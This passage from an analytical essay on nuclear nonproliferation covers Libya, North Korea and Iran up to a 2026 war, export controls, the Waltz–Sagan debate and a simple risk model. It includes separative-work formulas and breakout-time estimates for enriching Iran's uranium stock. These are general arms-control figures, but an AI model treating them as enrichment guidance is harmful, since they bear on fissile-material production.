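Libya owned designs and genuine parts for six years and still had only a few centrifuges. This doesn't show, as is often claimed, that blueprints are useless to people without the skills to follow them. Libya stopped before its large order was complete, so nobody knows what its engineers would have done with 10,000 centrifuges and more time. The network was also selling something close to a finished plant to a customer who could not have designed one.

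### Knowledge that is not in the drawings

One explanation for Libya's slow progress is that it lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down, such as a machinist's feel for when a part is good enough. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapon designers and studied the history of several countries' weapons programmes. They concluded in 1995 that making a bomb depends heavily on judgement that experienced people pass on to newcomers.

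They concluded from this that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a sense have been "uninvented". The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of how to build one.

A long delay after a theft doesn't by itself show that a lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. That took almost as long as the Americans had needed to develop the original. But the Soviet Union also had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, all of which would have taken time even if its designers had known everything the Americans did.

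Centrifuges may be a better example, because the skill lies in running them reliably. Kroenig notes that inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from crashing, and that foreign technicians can spare a country much of this trial and error. Alexander Montgomery, whose work Kroenig discusses, argues that countries that receive nuclear technology without this experience still struggle to build a bomb. This fits the difference between Pakistan, which had Khan and the Chinese technicians, and Libya, which was short of experienced people.

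Management may matter as much as skill. Jacques Hymans has argued that authoritarian rulers often ruin their own weapons programmes by bullying and interfering with their scientists. The failure of Gaddafi's programme in Libya fits that explanation as well as it fits a lack of skill, and one case is not enough to tell which is right.

### Kemp's case against relying on export controls

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation, thinks all of this makes centrifuges look harder to build than they are. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge. Kemp concludes that fourteen of them succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014), and that many or most developing countries could now do the same.

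Kemp argues that the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, is no harder to make now, while factories, tools and engineering education have improved almost everywhere. Lack of access to technology held countries back at first, but he thinks it stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports his finding that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped the past centrifuge programmes he studied. Secret centrifuge plants are very hard to detect, so inspectors may not catch what export controls miss. Kemp therefore wants governments to put less effort into withholding technology and more into reducing countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

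If dozens of countries could enrich uranium on their own but have not tried, most must be holding back for reasons other than denial. This is a serious challenge to the idea that denial explains why so few countries have the bomb.

But a working centrifuge is not enough for a bomb. A country needs thousands of machines that run together for months, and then has to turn the uranium into a weapon. Kemp's fourteen successes show that many countries could take the first step without much help, though Libya failed even at that in the 1980s. Countries that wanted a bomb also kept buying abroad. They rarely develop their programmes alone, according to the summary of a Carnegie (2010) event where Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who studies illicit nuclear trade, discussed their research. Perhaps they could have managed without imports and bought parts because it was quicker. If so, export controls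 delayed them but did not determine whether they could get a bomb.

Kroenig and Kemp may both be right, but about different periods. Most of the nine countries in Kroenig's data had their first weapons before 1980, when foreign help could still make up for something a country lacked. If Kemp is right about the years since, the same help matters less now.

Export controls also help expose secret nuclear programmes, a use that holds up against much of Kemp's argument. Britain discovered Pakistan's enrichment programme because Pakistan tried to buy inverters, and intelligence agencies exposed Libya's by following a shipment. A country that has to buy abroad leaves traces, even when the sale goes through. But if Kemp is right that many countries could now make everything at home, a government willing to go more slowly can avoid leaving traces.

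## Violations found but not ended in North Korea and Iran

Libya gave up what it had bought from Khan's network, but North Korea and Iran, which had bought from the same network, continued their nuclear programs. Both were parties to the NPT when outsiders discovered they were breaking its rules. Other governments then spent decades trying to make them stop.

### The plutonium missing from North Korea's declaration

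North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. By then it had run a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, for six years and built a reprocessing plant next to it. It told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

Inspectors checked this by taking environmental samples inside the plant and having laboratories date the plutonium in them. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of the reprocessing. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is roughly

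2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This comes to 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The samples had three different ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. It had admitted to doing so only once.

The inspectors could not tell how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. American intelligence judged in 1993 that North Korea more likely than not already had one or two bombs. To find out more, the IAEA asked to sample two waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it was leaving the treaty.

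The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council within weeks. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Inspectors had caught the false declaration in less than a year, but they still could not visit the waste sites.

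### Why the United States did not attack

In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor's fuel rods, about 8,000 in all, and refused to set aside the ones that would have let inspectors reconstruct the reactor's history. The rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, about three significant quantities by the IAEA's measure and enough for five or six bombs by American estimates.

William Perry, the US defence secretary, had his staff plan an attack on Yongbyon. He later wrote that he was confident it would have destroyed the plants without spreading radiation. But North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres from the border and within artillery range. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, American commanders told President Bill Clinton that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in the first 90 days. Bombing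 Yongbyon would also have done nothing about the plutonium North Korea had already separated, because nobody outside the country knew where it was.

Clinton was preparing to seek sanctions and send more troops when former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and persuaded Kim Il Sung to offer a freeze. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building two much larger reactors, and let inspectors watch the sites and seal the fuel rods in storage. In return, an international consortium was to build two power reactors less suitable for making weapons plutonium, and the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

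Critics objected that the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping what the treaty already forbade. The deal also let North Korea put off accounting for its earlier plutonium, the issue that had started the crisis, until the new reactors were well advanced.

But the freeze held at Yongbyon for eight years. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the two unfinished reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year once complete, enough for 34 bombs even at the IAEA's cautious figure of 8 kilograms each. By the time the deal collapsed, the two reactors had decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. The United States had spent about $400 million, mostly on oil. South Korea and Japan paid most of the roughly $1.5 billion that went into the new reactors, which were never completed.

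### North Korea's withdrawal and first test

The agreement broke down over enrichment, the other route to a bomb. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was buying equipment for a centrifuge plant, and an American envoy confronted North Korean officials that October. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoirs that he had wanted a way to break the agreement and that the intelligence gave him one.

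The oil shipments stopped, and in December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. The IAEA again reported the case to the Security Council, which again took no action.

North Korea restarted the reactor and reprocessed the stored rods, and on 9 October 2006 it tested a bomb. The Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea shut the reactor down for a while after later talks, but it carried out five more tests by 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

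The United States confronted North Korea in 2002 over suspected uranium enrichment. The suspicion was correct, since North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant in 2010. But in 2002 that plant was still years away, while the sealed fuel rods could supply a bomb within months. The United States gave up a working freeze on the nearer danger without having a way to stop either program. It was also preparing to invade Iraq, which made it even less willing than in 1994 to risk war with North Korea.

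### Iran's hidden sites, sanctions and sabotage

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was to hold an enrichment plant for tens of thousands of centrifuges. Keeping the sites secret was not clearly illegal, because the rule then in force usually required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by importing uranium and testing centrifuges without telling them, and that it had hidden some of this work for 18 years.

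Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and it let inspectors use the wider powers of the Additional Protocol until February 2006. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also halted organised work on a warhead in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. The American invasion of Iraq earlier in 2003 may have made that pressure more convincing.

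A new Iranian government then resumed enrichment. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council passed a series of sanctions when Iran ignored an order to halt (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The sanctions did not stop Iran from installing more centrifuges. It had 164 in 2003 and about 19,000 ten years later. But American and European sanctions cut its oil exports by more than half from 2012, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 on a promise to get the sanctions lifted.

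The United States and Israel were also sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme. A computer program called Stuxnet got into the control system at the Natanz enrichment plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Officials in the Obama administration told the journalist David Sanger that it had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Some analysts doubt this, because Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

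Assassins, widely assumed to be working for Israel, also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. After the November 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the early warhead work, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment and less access for inspectors. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz. So sabotage may have delayed individual plants while also giving the government a reason to go further.

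### What the 2015 agreement changed

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its main purpose was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Making the uranium into a working bomb would take longer, but that work is easier to hide.

Breakout time depends on the number of centrifuges and, even more, on the uranium that a country has already enriched. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

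*W* = *P·V*(*p*) + *T·V*(*t*) − *F·V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

*P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The agreement allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges, each of which does about 0.9 units a year. For one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment, the formula gives approximately these results:

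| Starting material | Work needed | Time with 5,060 old centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7 percent | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| Power-station fuel, 3.67 percent | 1,460 units | 4 months |
| Uranium at 60 percent | 60 units | 5 days |

(The table assumes waste at 0.3, 0.7 and 20 percent respectively, and leaves out the time needed to rearrange the pipes between machines.)

The agreement therefore limited both the machines and the uranium. Iran could enrich only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That is about a quarter of what it would need for one bomb. To make a bomb, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, so the negotiators estimated a breakout time of about a year, up from two to three months before the agreement.

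Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak and accepted the Additional Protocol again. In return, it got sanctions relief and access to tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. Verifying the agreement and the protocol cost far less, at €10.4 million a year according to the IAEA (2025), including €4.6 million in voluntary contributions.

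Opponents in the United States and Israel made the serious objection that the main limits were temporary. Limits on the number of centrifuges would begin to loosen in January 2026, and limits on enrichment and the uranium stock would end in 2031. President Obama acknowledged that breakout time could then shrink almost to zero. He defended the deal by arguing that having a year's warning until then was better than having only two months' warning from the start, and that a future president would still have all the same options.

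President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

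### The strikes of June 2025

Since 2019 the IAEA had also been investigating traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes this as the agency's second major inquiry into Iran, after one that ran from 2002 to 2015. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to explain the traces. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

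Iran had accumulated far more enriched uranium than the agreement would have allowed. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Director General Rafael Grossi estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the attacks began. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to that level. Iran's stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the basis for the widely reported figure of ten bombs.

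The strikes severely damaged the known plants. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group, estimated they had left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that they had delayed it by a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years.

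Grossi took a position in between, saying in November 2025 that the strikes had delayed Iran "considerably" but that it could rebuild its capabilities, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60 percent had likely survived.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Replacing the industrial plants would take years, but Iran would not need them all to make one bomb. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb from 60 to 90 percent takes about 60 units of separative work. A single cascade of 174 newer centrifuges, each performing perhaps 5 units a year, could do this in about four weeks. The cascade would fit in a small building, and the IAEA has not been able to check how many centrifuges Iran has made since 2021.

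*Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) calls the June 2025 strikes a major blow to both Iran's programme and international verification. Before the strikes, the IAEA was conducting inspections in Iran almost daily. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the arrangement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a new resolution against Iran.

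### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The heaviest fighting eased in April, but the war has not ended. Iran has closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas, and the United States is blockading Iran by sea.

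Trump says he started the war to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The attacks damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a plant that makes heavy water. The IAEA also saw damage about 350 metres from the reactor at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station. But inspectors cannot tell whether the war has brought Iran closer to a bomb or further from one.

Bushehr is the only declared site IAEA inspectors have visited since the war began. In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency has lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium in addition to the 440.9 kilograms. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a translation, pointed out that being unable to rule out diversion does not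 prove that Iran has diverted anything.

Some evidence comes from outside Iran. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular truck traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its uranium, but it is not possible to tell from the traffic what is inside. Grossi said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair the bombed plants.

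That is less reassuring because Iran may be able to enrich uranium elsewhere. In June 2025 it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the attacks began before inspectors could see it. They still do not know exactly where the plant is, and Reuters reports that they are "increasingly concerned" about it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also names a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild the programme. If Iran has a hidden plant, inspectors would need a tip to find it, as they did elsewhere. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

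On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Iran's government says it has not broken its obligations and that American and Israeli attacks caused what others call non-compliance (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks do explain why inspectors cannot enter the bombed sites, but they don't explain the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which came before them and concerned much older material. Iran has also accused Grossi of partiality, which Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums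 and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026) treats as part of Iran's response to the strikes.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November and told it to let inspectors return, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's deputy foreign minister had said a few days earlier that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions were met. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually.

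Iran is still a party to the NPT. Its lawmakers had registered ten withdrawal proposals by late October, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, but the government had not changed its official position against building nuclear weapons. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported that month that the government was considering a Russian offer to take its uranium enriched to 60 percent. Accepting would remove Iran's quickest route to a bomb if inspectors could confirm that it had handed over all of that uranium.

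### The dispute at the 2026 review conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, while the war continued. On the last day, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on an agreed text. He said he had seen there was no consensus and had not put the draft forward, so no single state had blocked it.

The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

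AP reported that, in their closing speeches, the United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator" that had avoided answering for its conduct, and Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to legitimise "unlawful attacks". Iran did break its safeguards agreement, but the treaty does not authorise members to bomb each other's nuclear plants. Israel, one of the two attackers, has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty.

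The two previous conferences had also failed. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. Goodman concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. That would probably make agreement easier, but a 2026 text that left out Iran would have barely addressed the treaty's most urgent problem. Viet called the third failure "disastrous", while Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought rhetorical support for the treaty was still strong but its foundations were cracking.

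### How much time these measures bought

Any estimate of delay is a guess about what a government would otherwise have done. With that caution, the main measures compare roughly as follows:

| Measure | Time bought | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994–2002 | About eight years without new plutonium at Yongbyon | About $2 billion; the question of the earlier plutonium left open |
| Suspension of Iranian enrichment, 2003–2006 | About two years | Few direct costs, but no lasting limits |
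| Stuxnet | A few months to two years | Damage that Iran soon repaired |
| Agreement with Iran, 2015 | About three and a half years within the limits, with a year's warning | Relief from sanctions; limits that would expire |
| Strikes of June 2025 | A few months to two years or more | Deaths, and loss of sight of the uranium |
| War since February 2026 | Unknown | A regional war, a closed strait and almost no inspections |

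The table has no row for sanctions because they seem to have worked mainly through the talks they encouraged. The rows cannot simply be added together. Iran's breakout time rose from a few months to a year under the 2015 agreement, then fell to less than two weeks after the agreement broke down.

North Korea took 14 years to test a bomb after inspectors caught its false declaration, and Iran has no known bomb 24 years after the exposure of Natanz. Both would probably have moved faster without outside interference, but outsiders cannot be credited with stopping Iran for all 24 years. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian weapons programme, so for much of that time Iran may have wanted only the ability to build a bomb quickly. Outside pressure deserves part of the credit if it helped persuade Iran's leaders to stop there, but Iran kept the technical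 means to go further.

The effort to restrain Iran ended in a war, and inspectors no longer know where the uranium is. But the inspections did not fail on their own. They worked under the 2015 agreement until the United States left it, and they still covered the main declared stock until the day Israel attacked. Supporters of the strikes can reply that inspectors were only counting the uranium while Iran came within days of having enough for a bomb, and that the old limits on centrifuges would be loosening by now anyway. But the limits on enrichment and on the uranium stock would have lasted until 2031, and under them Iran could not have built up uranium enriched to 60 percent without inspectors seeing it break the agreement.

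On present evidence, the 2015 agreement provided warning time with much less harm than the bombing has. But the strikes destroyed equipment that the agreement had allowed Iran to keep, and if Iran never rebuilds, they may turn out to have provided more. Nobody can tell yet, because the inspectors who could have measured the result are not there.

Other governments will notice that North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb without being attacked, while Iran stayed in, stopped short of building one and was attacked twice. Some may conclude that it is safest to finish a weapon quickly and in secret. South Korea and Taiwan are counterexamples, since both stopped their weapons programs early and neither was bombed. But they could rely on American support in return, which Washington has never offered Iran.

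## What the nuclear cases have in common

Nine governments in the cases so far tried to build nuclear weapons or seriously considered it. Outsiders tried to stop them by different means and at different stages.

| Country | What outsiders withheld or destroyed | Who had leverage | When outsiders saw the programme | What happened | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | French reprocessing plant | United States, through troops and loans | 1974, before Seoul signed for the plant | Stopped in 1976 | No bomb 50 years later |
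| Taiwan | Reprocessing, then its research reactor | United States, through arms sales and power reactors | By 1974 | Stopped in 1988, after broken promises | No bomb 38 years later |
| Iraq | Osirak reactor | Hardly anyone before 1991 | 1991, for the secret enrichment | War and inspections ended it | Disputed for the 1981 attack; no bomb since 1991 |
| Libya | Shipment of centrifuge parts | United States and Britain, through sanctions | By 2003, before it had a working plant | Gave up in 2003 | No bomb 23 years later |
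| India | Fuel and equipment, but only after its test | Canada and the United States, weakly | Suspected by 1972 | Tested in 1974 | Probably none |
| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant, some electrical parts | United States, until it needed Pakistan's help in 1979 | 1976 | Bomb by the late 1980s | Perhaps a few years |
| South Africa | Arms, but not the means of enrichment | Trading partners, through sanctions | 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site | Built six bombs, then dismantled them | Little |
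| North Korea | New plutonium, from 1994 to 2002 | China, which opposed sanctions | 1992 | Tested in 2006 | About eight years |
| Iran | Uranium and centrifuges, by agreement and then by bombing | United States and Europe, through oil sanctions | 2002 | No known bomb | Unknown |

The last column is the least reliable. For example, South Korea has gone 50 years without a bomb, but American pressure in 1976 can't explain that whole period.

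### Seven conditions

Denial worked best where most of these conditions held:

1. The weapon needed a physical input that nobody could copy. A government with 4 kilograms of plutonium has to produce or steal the next 4.
2. Few suppliers sold the equipment. When France backed out, South Korea had nowhere else to go. When Canada cut India off, the Soviet Union took over.
3. The plants took years to build, and buying parts for them left traces.
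4. Other governments found out early, while the programme could still be stopped cheaply.
5. Some outsider could take away something the government needed more than the bomb.
6. The great powers agreed, or at least did not help the other side.
7. Few governments badly wanted the bomb.

Detecting a weapons programme early did little good without leverage over the country running it. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test, and Britain spotted Pakistan's enrichment programme about a decade before Pakistan had a weapon. Leverage was not enough on its own, because a country under pressure could promise to stop and secretly continue, as Taiwan did repeatedly.

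A country can also have a powerful ally without being open to pressure from it. Potter cites Solingen's finding that American and Soviet commitments to Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan did not lead any of them to renounce nuclear weapons. An ally often has other priorities. Waltz observed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that stopping the spread was a high priority for American governments but never the highest. In 1980, for example, President Carter approved a shipment of nuclear fuel to India, although India refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection. He said he wanted better relations with countries that could help check Soviet expansion.

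Leverage also requires large commitments. Waltz thought the most effective way to persuade a country to forgo the bomb was to guarantee its security, preferably with American troops on its soil. But he asked how many countries the United States wanted to garrison.

In 2004 the IAEA gave a shorter list of what inspections need: adequate authority, all available information, a credible way to enforce compliance, and international consensus. Enforcement and consensus have been the hardest of these to get. The agency has gained authority and information since 1991, but in 2026 Russia and China could still veto new sanctions on Iran.

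Weak demand probably made it practical to meet the other six conditions. In Kaplow's data, no more than six treaty members were seeking weapons at any one time, so diplomats and intelligence agencies could give each a lot of attention. If thirty governments had tried at once, Washington could hardly have threatened all of them, and some would have been allies it needed.

Nine cases are too few to show which of the conditions are essential. Seven conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 128 ways, and the nuclear record contains only a few of these. The list also comes from cases whose outcomes are already known, which makes it easy to find a pattern. The first condition is the most likely to be essential, because the work of both suppliers and inspectors depended on it.

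### What counted as success

Nonproliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it. Six countries acquired them in the 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, about one every four years. Four more did so in the next 56 years, or one every 14 years. Potter thinks it more likely than not that the treaty helped to slow the spread. It can't account for the whole change, since the countries with the strongest motives and the largest industries mostly acquired weapons first.

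The people who designed the nonproliferation system settled on rules that states would accept, not the most foolproof ones available. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy did not believe they could prevent the spread of the bomb. She also points out that most proliferation crises have been arguments about where peaceful use ends, so states had to negotiate even the boundary that inspectors monitored.

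One failure every 14 years is tolerable only if the world can withstand each one. So far it has, because each time denial failed, the new owner was a government that others could deter. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired the bomb against other countries' wishes, and none has used it.

### Waltz and Sagan on new nuclear states

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful than no spread at all, and that the United States had tried too hard to stop it.

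Waltz thought that even a small arsenal would deter an attack, because an enemy could never be sure of finding and destroying every warhead. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not promise to destroy them all. Leaders in a nuclear war would be unsure whether their country would survive, rather than just whether it would win, as in a conventional war, and he thought this would restrain almost anyone.

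Waltz argued that even dictators with a reputation for recklessness become cautious when foreign retaliation might cost them power. He pointed to Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the usual examples at the time among people who worried about new nuclear states. He also thought a secret attack was unlikely, because the attacker could not count on staying unidentified. A nuclear-armed Libya would even have to worry about being blamed for someone else's attack.

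Waltz did not want nuclear weapons to spread quickly, because new owners and their neighbours needed time to adjust. He also accepted that a small nuclear state might one day use its weapons. But he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stay out of such a war, so the damage would be regional.

His best-known critic is Scott Sagan of Stanford University. According to an abstract on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, Sagan objects that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, and that they do not always do what a sensible leader would want. Sagan does not claim that the leaders of new nuclear states are irrational.

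Waltz held that a deterrent force must be able to survive an attack, must not depend on firing at the first warning, and must be safe from accidents and unauthorised use. He expected new nuclear states to meet these requirements because they would have every incentive to. Sagan doubts that incentives are enough, since even the United States had trouble meeting them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force went ahead with a test launch of a long-range missile from California, and staff at a Montana missile base gave themselves the ability to launch without outside authorisation. Waltz and Sagan later wrote a book with the same title as the 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, in which Sagan argues that new nuclear states will have weaker controls than the United States had.

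India and Pakistan are the obvious test of Waltz's view. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for about two months. The fighting stayed limited, which fits his view, but Pakistan's decision to send troops across the line doesn't fit his other claim, that nuclear weapons make adversaries more cautious with each other.

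The two were still arguing in 2010, when Waltz credited nuclear weapons with 65 years of peace, according to The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*. Sagan replied in *Sagan Responds* that Waltz exaggerated how much peace they bring. The record can't settle this. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, and none has used them in war in that time. But even if the chance of nuclear war had been an alarming 1 percent every year, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of getting through those 77 years without one.

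The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz a "completely unfair fight", because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is a good reason to prefer Sagan's policy even if Waltz's theory is usually correct.

Waltz's argument also applies only once a country has the bomb. A country can be attacked while it is trying to build one, as Iraq and Iran were. Waltz did see that such attacks would achieve little, and wrote soon after the Osirak raid that it had made Arab governments more determined to build nuclear weapons. But governments have kept launching them, and the war with Iran is one of the harms of proliferation even though Iran has no known bomb.

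Waltz also pointed out that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and asked what government would risk losing them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a group without cities, but Sagan's worries about poor control would apply to such a group at least as strongly.

### What happens when more actors are capable

Suppose that about 40 states have been capable of building a bomb since 1970, that each was equally likely to acquire one in any year, that the risk stayed constant, and that one state's success did not affect another's. Four acquisitions in 56 years is about 0.07 a year, or 0.18 percent a year for each state. The chance that nobody acquires a weapon in *t* years is then

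*P* = e^(−*N* × *q* × *t*)

where *N* is the number of capable actors and *q* is each one's annual chance. For 40 states and five years this gives 70 percent. If 400 actors were capable and each had the same annual chance, it would fall to 3 percent, and we should expect three or four acquisitions in those five years. Each actor would be no more dangerous than before.

The figure of 40 countries able to make nuclear weapons is an old rule of thumb. Waltz cited Joseph Nye's estimate that more than forty could make their own. ElBaradei (2004), in *'[V]erification and diplomacy, used in conjunction, can be effective'*, mentioned estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how, though they would still need fissile material. CBS News' *Dozens Have Nuke Potential* reports a stronger claim he made to *Le Monde*, that 35 or 40 countries could produce a weapon within months. In 2006 he spoke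 of 20 or 30 states besides the nine that had weapons, according to The Daily Star's *30 new countries could acquire nuclear arms*.

These estimates use different definitions, and the number hardly changed between 1981 and 2004, which is odd because industry spread around the world in that time. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, the true number today is probably well above 40. A higher number would not change the 70 percent, which depends only on the four acquisitions, but it would mean that each capable state is less dangerous on average, so the result for 400 actors would be less bleak.

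The other assumptions matter at least as much:

| Assumption | Five years without an acquisition, among the original states | The same, among 400 actors |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 3% |
| 80 capable states, not 40 | 70% | 17% |
| True rate at the low end of what four events allow | 91% | 38% |
| True rate at the high end | 40% | 0.01% |
| The 360 extra actors are a tenth as likely to succeed | 70% | 51% |
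| Half of all five-year periods carry no risk and the rest carry double | 74% | 50% |

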